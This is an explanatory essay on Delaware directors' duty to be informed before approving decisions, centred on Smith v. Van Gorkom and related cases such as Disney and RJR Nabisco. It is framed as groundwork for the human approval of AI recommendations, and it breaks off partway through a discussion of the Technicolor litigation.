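# Corporate directors' duty to be informed before approving decisions, and what it implies for approving AI recommendations

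## What does the law ask of directors before they approve a decision?

A company's shareholders elect a board of directors, a small group with the legal power to run the company. The directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, set long-term plans and approve the largest transactions. Other people prepare most of what they approve, so company law asks directors to inform themselves before they vote, and in return courts seldom second-guess the vote. Courts have spent decades working out what counts as informed approval by a director, and that work is relevant outside the boardroom now that AI systems draft recommendations for a person to approve.

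Most of the examples here come from Delaware, where more than half of large American public companies are incorporated. The state has a specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, and an unusually extensive body of case law.

### The board and the people it answers to

Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a company's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board. In a large company, it is mostly employees who manage the business, under the board's direction. The company may have tens of thousands of employees and about ten directors, most of them non-executive, meaning they do not work in the company's management. The board might meet six or eight times a year. Before each meeting, directors receive a board pack, the set of papers for the agenda, nearly all of which managers or outside advisers have written.

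The board must make some decisions itself. In a merger, the directors must approve the agreement before the shareholders vote on it. Justice Horsey wrote in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the case in which a Delaware board lost the courts' protection, that directors may not simply pass the question on to the shareholders. A board can delegate a great deal to its committees, but not the approval of a merger. These rules are meant to ensure that identifiable people with duties to the owners answer for the decision, whoever did the work behind it. Section 141(b) requires every director to be a natural person, which rules out both another company and a computer program.

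Directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders. The Court of Chancery explained in *In re Trados* (2013), excerpted in Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*, that directors must seek to increase the company's long-term value for its "residual claimants", the people who get what is left once the company has met its contracts and debts. Ordinarily those are the common stockholders. Directors need not follow the stockholders' short-term wishes, and people with contractual claims on the company mostly have to rely on their contracts.

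The duties themselves are two:

- The **duty of care** is the duty to act with the attention and diligence that the role requires. One part of it is the duty to be informed, which means gathering and considering the relevant information before deciding. Directors don't have to read everything. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide to the law, limits the duty to material information (information important enough to bear on the decision at hand) and adds that directors should review what managers give them critically and not accept it blindly.
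- The **duty of loyalty** is the duty to act in good faith for the company and not for personal gain. A director who votes for a deal because it enriches the director's own business breaches it, and so does one who knowingly has the company break the law to make money.

Older opinions list good faith as a third duty. Since 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court has treated it as part of loyalty.

### The business judgment rule, and how a lawsuit runs

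*Aronson v. Lewis*, a 1984 Delaware Supreme Court decision, contains the best-known statement of the business judgment rule. Courts presume that directors making a business decision acted "on an informed basis, in good faith" and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Anyone challenging the decision must rebut that presumption. Under the same opinion, the presumption depends on directors having informed themselves, before deciding, of all material information reasonably available to them.

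Suppose a board approves an acquisition, the acquisition goes badly, and a stockholder sues. Roughly, the case then goes like this.

1. The loss fell on the company, so the claim belongs to the company, and normally the board decides whether the company sues anyone. The stockholder must either ask the board to bring the claim and show that it wrongly refused, or plead specific facts showing that these directors could not consider the request impartially. Many suits end here.
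2. The court chooses a test. If most of the directors who decided were independent and had no personal stake, it applies the business judgment rule. For some situations in which directors face subtler temptations, such as fighting off a takeover or selling the company, there is an intermediate test called enhanced scrutiny, under which directors must show that they acted reasonably.
3. Under the business judgment rule, the stockholder has to prove that the directors breached a duty. If the complaint is that they did not know enough, the stockholder must prove gross negligence, the degree of carelessness, well beyond an ordinary mistake, at which Delaware law treats a decision as uninformed.
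4. If the stockholder can't prove it, the decision stands unless no rational business purpose could explain it.
5. If the stockholder can, the presumption falls and the burden moves to the directors, who must now prove that the transaction was "entirely fair". That covers both how they went about the deal and the price. Sincerity doesn't help them at this stage, because the test is objective.

Directors who lose the presumption can therefore still win the case. As Justice Holland explained in *Emerald Partners v. Berlin* (2001), a court's decision to examine a deal for fairness does not mean that the directors are liable, and they can win by showing that the deal was fair. If they fail, an exculpation clause, which many company charters contain, may still free them from paying damages for breach of the duty of care.

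In *Emerald Partners*, the presumption was never available to the directors. In 1987 Craig Hall, the chairman, chief executive and 52.4% owner of May Petroleum, proposed that it merge with thirteen companies of his own, mostly in real estate services. The outside directors hired the investment bank Bear Stearns to provide a fairness opinion, a letter stating whether a deal's price is fair from a financial point of view. But Hall was on both sides of the deal, so the directors still had to prove at trial that it was fair. The Supreme Court sent the case back in 2001, thirteen years after the suit began, because the trial court had applied the exculpation clause without first deciding whether the merger was fair.

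Since a 2025 amendment, section 144 of the statute has barred courts from awarding damages against directors because of a conflict if disinterested directors who know the material facts approve the deal in good faith and "without gross negligence". Deals with a controlling stockholder have their own, stricter conditions. So even when the concern is loyalty, directors' liability can now depend heavily on whether the people approving the deal were properly informed.

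Lawyers disagree about how the business judgment rule works. *The Duty of Care and the Business Judgment Rule*, a treatise chapter, sets out two readings. On one, the rule is a lenient standard of review, under which the court judges the directors' conduct but finds them liable only for gross negligence or recklessness, not ordinary negligence. On the other, it is a doctrine of abstention, under which the court does not look at the merits of the decision unless the stockholder shows that one of the rule's preconditions is missing. The readings often lead to the same result, but they differ on the role of information. On the abstention reading, being informed is a precondition for the court's restraint, so a board that did not inform itself cannot claim that restraint, however sensible its decision looks. The condition in *Aronson* fits the abstention reading rather well, while the gross negligence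 test fits the standard-of-review reading.

### Why courts look at the process

Either way, a court applying the rule asks how the board reached its decision, not whether the decision was wise or turned out well, as the law firm RAM LLP explains in *Delaware's Business Judgment Rule*. This can seem backwards, because shareholders care about results and even a careful board can lose a billion dollars.

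Part of the explanation is hindsight. People who know how something ended tend to think it was foreseeable, and a judge hearing a case years later always knows how it ended. In the Citigroup case of 2009, the Court of Chancery rejected stockholders' claim that the bank's directors were liable for failing to monitor its exposure to the subprime mortgage market. In a passage quoted by the law firm Gibson Dunn (2009), the court warned against "hindsight evaluations" of business decisions and said that directors are not liable for a "failure to predict the future". Looking at process reduces the effect of hindsight but doesn't eliminate it. Nobody sues over a careless decision that made money, and minutes that would have looked ordinary can look thin after a disaster. The gross negligence test leaves some margin for that.

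Judges also lack the expertise to evaluate business decisions. They are trained in law, and even a Chancery judge who has read hundreds of merger agreements has probably never had to decide whether to build a factory. They can much more easily tell whether directors received the papers, had time to read them and asked about the obvious gaps. The statute also supports leaving business decisions to directors, since it gives the board the management of the company.

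The argument Delaware's judges have pressed hardest is about risk. In *Gagliardi v. TriFoods* (1996), quoted in the blog post *The Myth of Shareholders' Economic Interest* (2009), Chancellor William Allen reasoned that shareholders benefit when directors who act in good faith and follow a minimally proper procedure can be confident that they won't be held liable for negligence. Suppose, for illustration, that a project costs $100 million and has a 60% chance of returning $250 million, and otherwise returns nothing. It makes $50 million on average, so shareholders who spread their money over many companies should want it. But a director who owns 0.1% of the stock would gain only $150,000 if it succeeded, and could owe $100 million if it failed and a court could make the director repay the loss. Any sensible director would vote against every project of this kind.

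I think that argument works less well for an owner whose whole fortune is in one company, and who may prefer a cautious board. It also doesn't excuse directors who fail to read the papers, since reading them doesn't make anyone more timid about good risks. Allen presumably kept a minimum of procedure in his formula for that reason.

### What directors should do, and what a court will enforce

The standard of conduct is what directors ought to do, while the standard of review is the test a court applies when it judges them. According to *Trados*, the standard of review is deliberately more lenient than the standard of conduct in every kind of case.

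The Walt Disney Company's hiring of Michael Ovitz as its president is a good example. In 1995 the board's compensation committee approved a contract under which Ovitz would receive a very large payment if Disney dismissed him without fault on his part. Disney did so about fourteen months later, and the payment came to roughly $130 million. In the Delaware Courts' published opinion in *In re Walt Disney* (2006), the Supreme Court described what the committee should ideally have had in front of it: a spreadsheet, prepared with a pay expert, showing what Ovitz would collect in each foreseeable situation, with somebody there to explain it. The committee had worked from a summary of terms, and the documentation was poor. The trial judge found that the process fell far short of best practice but that the members knew enough about the possible size of the payment, and so had not breached their duty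 of care. The Supreme Court agreed. ("Best practice" is a higher bar than the duty of care strictly sets, but the case does show how far a board can fall below good conduct and still win.)

A legal victory is thus weak evidence that a board did its job well, because it means only that the board was not grossly negligent or that nobody could prove it was.

### When there is no decision to review

The business judgment rule covers decisions, including a deliberate decision to do nothing. Under *Aronson*, it does not cover directors who never considered a matter at all. That case falls under a separate oversight duty, which requires directors to maintain and heed a system for reporting risks to the board. The oversight duty applies even when the board has no proposal before it, whereas the duty to be informed concerns what directors knew about a particular proposal when they voted on it.

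Delaware courts were slow to accept that directors have a duty to monitor their company. In 1963 the state's Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion had no duty to set up a "system of espionage" over employees. In *Caremark* (1996), a case about illegal payments for patient referrals at a health care company, the Court of Chancery read that ruling narrowly and said that boards should make sure a reasonable reporting system exists. Lawyers still call this the *Caremark* duty. The Supreme Court adopted the *Caremark* standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and placed the duty under loyalty, because a breach requires bad faith and even gross carelessness is not enough.

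The treatise chapter *Functions And Powers Of Directors* describes two ways directors can breach this duty. They can utterly fail to set up any reporting system or controls, or they can set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. Both are hard to prove. In *Stone*, the claim against a bank's directors failed even though the bank had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its staff did not report suspicious transactions.

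In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit against directors of Blue Bell, one of the largest American ice cream makers, to proceed, though it did not find anyone liable. According to the opinion, the company had a listeria outbreak in 2015, recalled all its products and laid off over a third of its workforce. The trial court had dismissed the suit partly because the company had food safety procedures. The Supreme Court reversed because, as the complaint described it, the board had no procedures of its own for overseeing food safety. The summary on the legal news site JD Supra says the directors had no committee for food safety, no regular process for managers to report on it and no schedule for discussing it. The court applied a modest standard, quoted in Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*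 (2019), that a board must "make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to put a reasonable monitoring system in place.

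## Why were the directors in Smith v. Van Gorkom held liable?

In January 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union liable, by three votes to two, because they had not informed themselves before voting to sell the company. Nobody accused them of fraud, bad faith or self-dealing. Trans Union was a Chicago company that earned most of its money by leasing railcars. On Saturday, September 20, 1980, its directors agreed to sell the whole company for $55 a share, about $690 million, to a business owned by the Pritzker family. The stock had closed the day before at a little over $37.

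Justice Horsey, who wrote for the majority, described the facts at length and called them essentially uncontradicted. The judges disagreed mainly about what to conclude from them.

### Where the $55 came from

Trans Union's heavy spending on equipment brought it investment tax credits, but it had too little taxable income to use them all. For years it had bought small companies to raise that income, and its chairman and chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, had lobbied Congress to pay out such credits in cash. By the end of August 1980 he was convinced that Congress would not. A buyer with plenty of taxable income could use the credits, so selling the company was one solution.

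The decision was not urgent. In July the board had seen a five-year forecast in which income grew by about 20% a year. The managers who wrote it did not list a sale among the company's options and concluded that there was "sufficient time" to choose a course.

The $55 price originated in estimates of how much debt the company could repay. Donald Romans, the chief financial officer, had looked into a leveraged buyout, in which the buyer borrows most of the purchase price and repays it from the acquired company's cash flow. His staff calculated that the company could repay the debt easily at $50 a share, but only with great difficulty at $60. At a meeting of senior managers on September 5, Van Gorkom vetoed a buyout by management because of the conflict of interest. But Van Gorkom, who was nearing mandatory retirement at 65, said he would take $55 each for his own 75,000 shares.

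Then, without telling the board, Van Gorkom asked the company's controller, Carl Peterson, to test a leveraged buyout at $55 a share. Peterson was to assume that a buyer would put in $200 million and borrow the rest, and to calculate whether the company could repay the loans within five years. He found that it could repay all but $50 million to $80 million. Van Gorkom was disappointed but took the plan anyway to Jay Pritzker, a well-known takeover specialist whom he knew socially. At Pritzker's home on September 13, Van Gorkom proposed the price himself and showed how Pritzker could finance it.

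A test like Peterson's measures how much debt a company can carry. This is related to what the company is worth, since both depend on cash flow, and Romans called his own numbers a first step towards a valuation. But Van Gorkom had chosen the five-year limit to make the deal attractive to a buyer. A buyer with more patience, or with a use for the tax credits, might have paid more, but nobody had tried to find out.

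### The meeting of September 20

Pritzker wanted an answer by Sunday evening. On Friday Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon the next day without telling the directors what it was for, apart from the company's president, Bruce Chelberg, who already knew. The senior managers met an hour before the board. All of them except Chelberg and Peterson opposed the deal. Romans thought the price too low. He also objected to a term that let Pritzker buy one million new Trans Union shares at $38, because it would discourage other bidders. (A rival who paid $60 a share would have handed Pritzker a $22 million profit on those shares.)

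Van Gorkom went ahead with the meeting, and nine of the ten directors attended; Thomas O'Boyle was ill. Van Gorkom spoke for twenty minutes, describing a merger agreement he had not read. Copies arrived too late for anyone to study. He did not mention that he had proposed the $55 price himself, or how he had arrived at it. He told the directors they only had to decide whether it was a fair price that the stockholders should have the chance to accept or reject, not whether it was the highest they could get.

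When asked, Romans said $55 was at the low end of what he considered fair. James Brennan, a lawyer Van Gorkom had hired the day before, advised the board that stockholders might sue if it rejected the offer, and that the law did not require a fairness opinion. Van Gorkom had not invited Trans Union's investment bank, Salomon Brothers, to the meeting.

The directors approved the sale after about two hours. It was a cash-out merger, in which shareholders receive cash for their shares and keep no stake in the business. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party he was hosting for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera. Neither he nor any other director had read it.

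### What the court found

Alden Smith, a stockholder, sued in December 1980. The trial judge ruled for the directors in 1982, reasoning that they had considered the deal at three meetings over four months and that their conduct over the whole period was informed. According to Thompson's *The Ascendance of the Delaware Supreme Court in American Corporate Law* (2025), the Supreme Court found the appeal difficult enough to hear three times, first with three justices and then twice with all five.

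The majority began by separating September 20 from everything that came later. A decision is informed or uninformed when the directors make it, so what they learned in January could not make them informed in September. About that Saturday the majority made three findings:

1. The directors did not adequately inform themselves about Van Gorkom's part in bringing about the sale and setting the price.
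2. They did not know the company's intrinsic value, meaning what the business as a whole was worth, as opposed to the price of a single share on the stock exchange.
3. In those circumstances they were, at a minimum, grossly negligent in approving the sale after two hours, with no notice and no emergency.

The court based its finding of gross negligence on the facts in combination. Horsey did not say that two hours is always too short, and he added in a footnote that directors need not read every contract word for word. But they do need some evidence from the time of the decision that they knew what they were doing.

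The court did not find that $55 was too low. The plaintiffs had not claimed that the price was grossly inadequate, and the majority thought this irrelevant to whether the board had been informed. Under this ruling, directors can breach their duty by approving a price without being informed, even if the price turns out to be good, although they would then owe no damages.

### "Good faith, not blind, reliance"

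The directors argued that they had relied on their own executives. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law, as it then stood, fully protected directors who relied in good faith on officers' reports. Two senior officers had spoken to the board about the deal.

Horsey objected to the substance of what Van Gorkom and Romans told the board, not to their having said it orally. Delaware courts had read the word "report" broadly enough to include even an officer's informal personal investigation. But Horsey wrote that a report must be pertinent to the matter before the board and must deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance". Van Gorkom described a document whose main terms he did not know, and Romans described a study of whether a buyer could finance a purchase, when the board had to decide whether the price was fair.

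He added that the circumstances should have made the directors ask questions. They had come to the meeting without notice, had no papers, had never discussed selling the company and faced a deadline of a day and a half. *Due Care as a Prerequisite for Protection Under the Business Judgment Rule*, a note in the *Washington University Law Quarterly*, interprets this to mean that the directors would have been obliged to inquire even if Van Gorkom had known the agreement thoroughly.

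The majority listed what nobody asked Romans:

- Why did he put $55 at the bottom of his range?
- Why had his department done the study, and how deep did it go?
- Could the directors see it?
- Could the finance department prepare a fairness study in the 36 hours that remained?

The directors did not question Donald Romans, the chief financial officer, about his calculations or what senior managers thought of the deal. The majority could tell from his trial testimony roughly what he would have answered. He would have said that the calculations were rough and meant to test the financing, and that most of the senior managers thought the timing wrong and the price inadequate. The directors also never asked Van Gorkom who had first suggested $55 a share, though they needed no financial training to ask any of these questions.

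By his own account, Romans told the board that running the numbers at various prices was not the same as having a valuation of the company. This further weakens the directors' claim of reliance, because they were relying on his figures for a purpose he had just disclaimed.

In court the directors also cited the five-year forecast and a Boston Consulting Group study of the company. But nobody had mentioned either document at the meeting, and the directors conceded that neither was a valuation.

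### The premium

The $55 price was 48% above the last closing price and 39% above the highest price of the previous six years. This premium was the directors' most natural defence, and many people would find it sufficient.

Horsey accepted that a large premium can be one reason to recommend a merger. But a premium alone shows only that the offer is higher than the market price, and Trans Union's directors did not trust the market price. They believed that investors had undervalued the stock for years, largely because of the unused tax credits, and they later told the shareholders so. The $55 offer was a 48% premium, but it would still have been too low if the business was worth $65 a share. The market price was also the price of a small holding that carried no control over the company. Trans Union's main asset was its cash flow, and the board never asked anyone to value it. The majority did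 not require an outside bank to do this, since the company's own staff could have done the work.

Two years after the judgment, Van Gorkom (1987) replied in *The 'big bang' for director liability* that a market price is what a willing buyer will pay, whatever chief executives think, and that most of them probably think their stock is undervalued. That is a reasonable point, because hardly any market price would count if an executive's complaint were enough to discredit it. He also wrote that the directors never decided that $55 was a fair price for the company, only that the offer was too good to let expire before the shareholders could vote on it. He had framed the choice in much the same way at the meeting, which may be why the directors asked so little. But Delaware law does not let a board leave a merger to the shareholders in that way.

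### The market test

The directors also argued that they had tested the price on the market. The merger could not close for months, and anyone who thought Trans Union was worth more could bid in the meantime. In principle, this is a better argument than pointing to the premium, because an actual bid is better evidence than a consultant's estimate of what buyers will pay for a company.

The majority rejected the directors' argument that a market test had confirmed the price. Under the agreement as Van Gorkom described it to the board, Trans Union could receive other offers for 90 days but could not seek them, and could give rival bidders only public information. Several directors testified that they had insisted on the right to accept a better offer and to share confidential information with other bidders, but neither condition appeared in the minutes. The only clause the directors could point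 to was an acknowledgement that they "may have a competing fiduciary obligation" to the shareholders. They never produced the agreement as it stood on September 20, despite repeated demands, and the court inferred that it would not have helped them. Two days after the meeting, the company announced a "definitive" agreement and did not mention that it could accept higher offers.

### The directors' experience, and *Gimbel v. Signal*

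The defence argued that the directors were experienced enough to judge a price on hearing it. Trans Union's five inside directors had worked for the company for a combined 116 years. The five outside directors included four chief executives of large companies and a former dean of the University of Chicago's business school.

In response, Horsey compared the case to *Gimbel v. Signal Companies, Inc.* (1974), in which a stockholder asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to stop Signal, a conglomerate, from selling its oil subsidiary for more than $480 million. Signal's board was also experienced. As Horsey described the case, management had negotiated the sale without telling the directors and then called a meeting on a day and a half's notice. The outside directors did not know the meeting's purpose, and the board approved the sale in a couple of hours without a current appraisal of the oil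 and gas. The Chancery judge halted the sale with a preliminary injunction. The facts closely resemble Trans Union's, except that Signal had the excuse of an energy crisis and an urgent need for cash.

*Gimbel* is shakier as a legal precedent. According to *Due Care as a Prerequisite for Protection Under the Business Judgment Rule*, the judge thought haste alone was probably not enough to defeat the business judgment rule. He granted the injunction because the plaintiff alleged a gross gap between the price and the subsidiary's value, and he said the ultimate question was value, not method. The Trans Union plaintiffs had made no such allegation about the $55 price. The remedies also differed. In *Gimbel*, the Delaware Court of Chancery could still stop the sale, and it doubted that damages against Signal's directors would be a meaningful alternative because the possible loss was around $300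 million. Trans Union's merger had closed by the time of the ruling, so damages were the only remedy left.

### The lawyer's advice

If Brennan advised the directors that the law required no fairness opinion, he was correct. (He never testified, and the court had only the directors' recollections.) But the advice did not help them, because a board without a fairness opinion still needs adequate information about value. In response to the warning that stockholders might sue over a refusal, Horsey observed that directors facing a difficult decision often get sued whatever they do. The business judgment rule protects an informed board that refuses an offer, so the prospect of a lawsuit did not justify the board in being "stampeded" into an uninformed acceptance.

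### Why the later meetings did not help

The majority agreed that a board can sometimes cure an uninformed decision by reconsidering it properly and in time. Trans Union's board met twice more to consider the deal before the shareholders voted.

The first of these meetings, on October 8, came after the head of the company's most profitable division warned that fifteen key people would resign unless Van Gorkom called off the merger. Van Gorkom went to Pritzker before he went to the board, and Pritzker agreed that Trans Union could now seek other offers. The directors approved this change before anyone had drafted it. When the text arrived on October 10, it let Trans Union leave the deal only if, by February 10, it had completed a better transaction or signed a definitive agreement for one, so a better offer was no longer enough. Van Gorkom signed without checking the text against what the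 board had approved. The majority found the directors grossly negligent a second time.

Two serious rival bidders still appeared. On December 2 the buyout firm Kohlberg Kravis Roberts, working with Romans and other managers, offered $60 a share, with about 80% of its financing arranged. Van Gorkom did not consider the offer firm because it depended on that financing, although Pritzker's had carried a similar condition. A few hours later the firm withdrew, saying that the head of Trans Union's railcar leasing business had dropped out of the buying group. Van Gorkom had just spoken to him about his participation but denied causing him to change his mind. Van Gorkom did not tell the directors about the bid when the board met that afternoon. General Electric's finance arm was prepared to offer $57 to $60 a share, but it needed another 60 to 90 days, and Pritzker would not extend the deadline.

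By January 26, 1981, the lawsuit had brought out most of the facts. With three lawyers present, the directors reviewed the whole history of the deal, including who had suggested the $55 price and what the senior managers had thought of it. They then voted unanimously to keep recommending the merger. This vote was their best evidence, because they made it knowing nearly all the facts.

Horsey replied that the directors were no longer free to refuse the merger. Their lawyers had told them that they could recommend it, oppose it or stay neutral, but the merger statute did not allow a board to oppose a merger or stay neutral while it remained committed to the agreement. The real alternative was to cancel the contract that their September vote had created. Pritzker would probably then have sued for breach, and nothing showed that the directors had considered cancelling.

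On February 10 the holders of about 70% of the shares voted for the merger, and about 7% voted against. An informed vote would have cured the board's failure, but the majority held that this vote was not informed, because the directors had not told shareholders that the board had no valuation, had presented Romans' financing range as a range of the company's value, and had not made clear why Van Gorkom chose $55. This lack of candour was a separate breach of duty.

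### The dissents

Justice McNeilly, dissenting, accepted the majority's statement of the law but thought the majority had misread the evidence throughout. He compared Justice Horsey's majority opinion to a lawyer's closing speech to a hostile jury.

McNeilly's main point was that the directors already knew most of what a report on the business would have told them. They had discussed the tax problem repeatedly and reviewed the forecast in July. In August they had heard about the Boston Consulting Group study, which took eighteen months to prepare and covered the profits, cash flow and prospects of every subsidiary. One outside director, Graham Morgan, had been involved in more than thirty takeovers. McNeilly wrote that people like that could make an informed decision on the spot. His argument has some merit. The price was roughly twelve times Trans Union's 1979 net income of $58.2 million,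 a calculation an experienced chief executive can do in his head.

McNeilly also believed the directors about the conditions they had set. He conceded that the clause on competing obligations was clumsy but thought its purpose was clear. He also took the market test seriously. Salomon Brothers approached more than 150 companies and stood to earn about $2.65 million if it found a bid of even $56 a share. Four companies showed some interest, but none of those approached made a firm proposal or complained of too little time or information. The $60 bid was withdrawn after three hours. If Trans Union was worth much more than $55 a share, it is odd that nobody committed to paying more.

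Justice Christie argued in a one-paragraph dissent that the Supreme Court should have deferred to the trial judge, who had found that the board was informed. Under Delaware practice, the court should overturn such findings only when they are clearly wrong, and Christie thought the record as a whole supported this one. Counting the trial judge, the six judges who ruled on the directors' conduct split evenly, which is uncomfortable for a finding as severe as gross negligence.

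The majority's argument about September 20 is still more convincing. Nearly everything McNeilly listed is either knowledge of the company or evidence that emerged later. He did not explain why nobody at the meeting asked where the price came from, and the *Washington University* note makes a similar complaint about the missing valuation. Some of his evidence even supports the majority. To show that the shareholders had adequate information, he cited a projection in their papers that net income might reach about $153 million by 1985, nearly three times the 1979 figure. A director who knew of that projection had good reason to ask whether $55 was enough.

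In *Roundtable Discussion* (Carney, Jacobs and colleagues, 2001), Robert Pritzker, who had owned the acquiring group with Jay, disputed some of the facts of the case. He said that Van Gorkom, not the Pritzkers, had set the hurried timetable, and that he had heard the Boston Consulting Group valued the company at $55 a share. The valuation claim is secondhand and conflicts with what the directors conceded in court. If he was right about the timetable, that hardly helps the directors, who could have extended their own chief executive's deadline more easily than a buyer's.

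### The damages order and the settlement

The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Court of Chancery to determine what Trans Union's shares had been worth on September 20, 1980. The directors would owe the difference if the shares had been worth more than $55 each. The plaintiffs represented the holders of about 12.7 million shares, so every extra dollar per share would have cost the directors about $12.7 million. According to the directors' lawyer, the plaintiffs wanted more than $100 million, or about $8 a share.

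All the directors faced the same liability, including O'Boyle, who had missed the September and October meetings through illness. The court had invited the directors to argue that some of them deserved separate treatment. The outside directors might have had a decent case, since most of what they knew about the deal came from Van Gorkom. But the directors kept a joint defense, and their lawyer said no when Justice Moore asked whether Van Gorkom and Chelberg were in a different position from the others. After the ruling, O'Boyle hired his own lawyer and tried to separate himself from the group. The majority said he was too late and noted that he had participated fully in the January meeting.

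The parties then settled for about $23 million, so no court ever decided what Trans Union was worth. The directors' liability insurance covered about $10 million. Robert Pritzker told Carney and colleagues that his family paid the rest, about $13.5 million as he remembered it, although the Pritzkers were no longer defendants. He thought that the directors had done nothing wrong and that his family had a moral duty to pay because it had gained from the deal. Each director's share would have been about $1.35 million. One director, presumably O'Boyle, had been in hospital throughout and would have gone bankrupt. Another had died, and his widow would have had to pay. In return, the family asked each director to give a tenth of his share to charity. Van Gorkom paid three or four of the others' donations.

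## How much information and deliberation is legally enough?

Delaware courts ask whether directors informed themselves, before deciding, of "all material information reasonably available to them". In practice, judges require less than these words literally say, and they excuse any shortfall that does not amount to gross negligence. If they applied the words literally, nearly every board would fail, because no group that meets for a morning considers every important fact that someone in a large company could find.

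### The words of the test

In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), an early appeal in the litigation over Disney's payment to Michael Ovitz, the Delaware Supreme Court explained that facts are "material" if they are relevant and important to directors who are trying to decide with care. Materiality therefore depends on the decision. For example, shareholders' tax positions are irrelevant when a board chooses a new head office, but they matter when it sells the company for cash, because shareholders who bought at a low price decades ago will owe tax on their gains. Horsey noted that Trans Union's directors had not asked about those taxes or about how the price of Pritzker's option had been calculated.

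The court in *Brehm* also said that directors need not consider facts outside the board's "reasonable reach". Whether a fact is within reach depends on time, cost and who has the information. Trans Union's board could have asked its own finance department for a valuation, and Horsey observed that insiders are often better placed than outsiders to gather such information. Facts that a manager keeps quiet about are harder to classify. Such a fact was reasonably available if an obvious question would have brought it out, but presumably not if the manager would have lied in response.

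As in the Trans Union case, courts count only the information available when the directors decided, which keeps judges from deciding cases by how things turned out. This rule can help directors as well as hurt them. Suppose a board buys a mine in March without a geological survey, and a survey in June shows excellent ore. The directors were still uninformed in March. If they had commissioned a competent survey before buying and the ore later ran out, a court could not hold that against them.

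### What counts as gross negligence

Delaware judges have described gross negligence in several ways. The oldest formula, which Horsey took from a 1933 Court of Chancery case, denies protection to "an unintelligent or unadvised judgment". In *Gimbel*, the 1974 case about Signal's oil subsidiary, the judge asked whether the directors had acted recklessly and outside the bounds of reason. By 2005, when the Court of Chancery decided *In re The Walt Disney Company Derivative Litigation*, the usual definition was reckless indifference to the stockholders, deliberate disregard of them, or actions outside the bounds of reason.

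That is a demanding test. In Delaware's ordinary injury cases, gross negligence means an extreme departure from the care a reasonable person would take, but the corporate definition is closer to recklessness. The corporate definition does not fit the 1985 Trans Union ruling well. Those directors were hasty and incurious, but it is hard to call them indifferent to stockholders for whom they were accepting a 48% premium. A judge who applied the later wording strictly might not have held them liable. The ruling is therefore more useful for recognizing a bad process than for deciding how bad a process must be before directors are liable.

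In *McPadden v. Sidhu* (2008), the directors of i2 Technologies, a software company, asked the executive who ran a subsidiary to find a buyer for it, although they knew he was interested in buying it himself. He and his partners bought it for $3 million and resold it two years later for more than $25 million. The Court of Chancery held that the complaint described gross negligence by the board, but dismissed the claim against the directors because the company's charter had an exculpation clause.

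Exculpation clauses do not cover bad faith, so stockholders' lawyers have argued that a board that fails badly enough to inform itself acts in bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected this argument in the 2006 Disney appeal, holding that gross negligence, including a failure to learn the available material facts, is not bad faith without something more, such as a conscious disregard of known duties. An outside director who is grossly uninformed therefore breaches a duty but normally owes no damages if the company has an exculpation clause.

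### Is the amount of information itself a business judgment?

Gathering more information usually takes time and money, and sometimes it means losing the deal. In *In re RJR Nabisco* (1989), Chancellor Allen concluded that deciding how much to gather is "itself a business judgment" of a kind that courts are badly equipped to make.

RJR Nabisco, a tobacco and food company, was sold in the largest buyout of the 1980s. Its chief executive and a group of investors bid against Kohlberg Kravis Roberts for it. According to Quimbee's *In re RJR Nabisco, Inc. Shareholders Litigation*, a summary for law students, the board ran the auction through a special committee and took great care to keep managers out of choosing who served on the committee. The last bids were $112 a share from the chief executive's group and $109 from Kohlberg Kravis Roberts. Part of each bid was in securities whose value was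 hard to judge, and the committee's bankers regarded the two bids as substantially equal. The committee took the $109 bid, which had a short deadline. Stockholders asked the court to stop the deal, arguing partly that the directors should have found out more about the rival bid before ending the auction, but Allen refused.

The principle seems capable of making the duty to be informed meaningless. If courts defer to directors on how much they should know, a board could always reply that it had judged two hours and no documents to be enough. There is also a regress, because directors need some information to judge how much to find out.

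The gross negligence test stops the regress by setting an outer limit. Allen applied that test and deferred to a choice that a sensible board could have made. The directors must also have actually made the choice. RJR Nabisco's committee knew what it was giving up by not asking for more, and had bankers to tell it what the securities might be worth. At Trans Union, the closest anyone came to making such a choice was when the company's president, Bruce Chelberg, asked the lawyer whether valuation opinions were necessary, which is a question about legal requirements. Nobody seems to have asked whether a valuation would be worth having, so the court had no judgment on that point to defer to.

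The principle still leaves directors with a smaller duty. They may stop gathering information early, even if stopping is a mistake, as long as they have some idea of what they don't know and a reason for going ahead without it. This standard suits a board facing a real deadline. It is less suitable when the person proposing the deal also created the deadline, and courts should defer less to the board in that case.

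### Disney and Technicolor

Disney's compensation committee did rather little before it approved Ovitz's terms in September 1995. It met for about an hour and also dealt with other business, including a $250,000 fee for the member who had negotiated with Ovitz. Ovitz later received roughly $130 million, of which nearly $39 million was cash and the rest was stock options. (Law firms writing in 2005 usually gave the total as $140 million.) The stockholders' suit took 37 days to try, and the trial judge's opinion ran to 174 pages, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *In re Walt Disney Co. Derivative Litigation*. The law firm Perkins Coie (2005) described the judge's criticism of the directors as sharp.

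The judge, Chancellor William Chandler, distinguished Disney from Trans Union mainly because the process a board needs depends on the size of the matter, according to Dorsey's *Lessons from Disney World* (2005). The payment was less than 1% of Disney's revenue for the year, whereas Trans Union's directors had sold the whole company. The committee members also already knew a lot. Ovitz was giving up an income of $20 million or more a year at the talent agency he had co-founded, and had asked for protection in case the new job went wrong, so a very large exit payment was a realistic possibility. Two of the four members had worked on the terms beforehand, one of them with a pay consultant.

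Chandler's reasoning on size is sensible, but it has the awkward consequence that a large company can waste more money than a small one before its directors need to be careful. Even so, $130 million was a great deal to commit without one page of arithmetic, which would have cost almost nothing to produce.

In the Technicolor litigation the board failed the test and the directors still owed nothing. In October 1982 the directors of Technicolor, a film-processing company, approved its sale to a company controlled by the investor Ronald Perelman for $23 a share. Cinerama, a minority stockholder, sued. The courts' criticisms resemble those in the Trans Union case:

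- The board had made no prudent search for alternatives.
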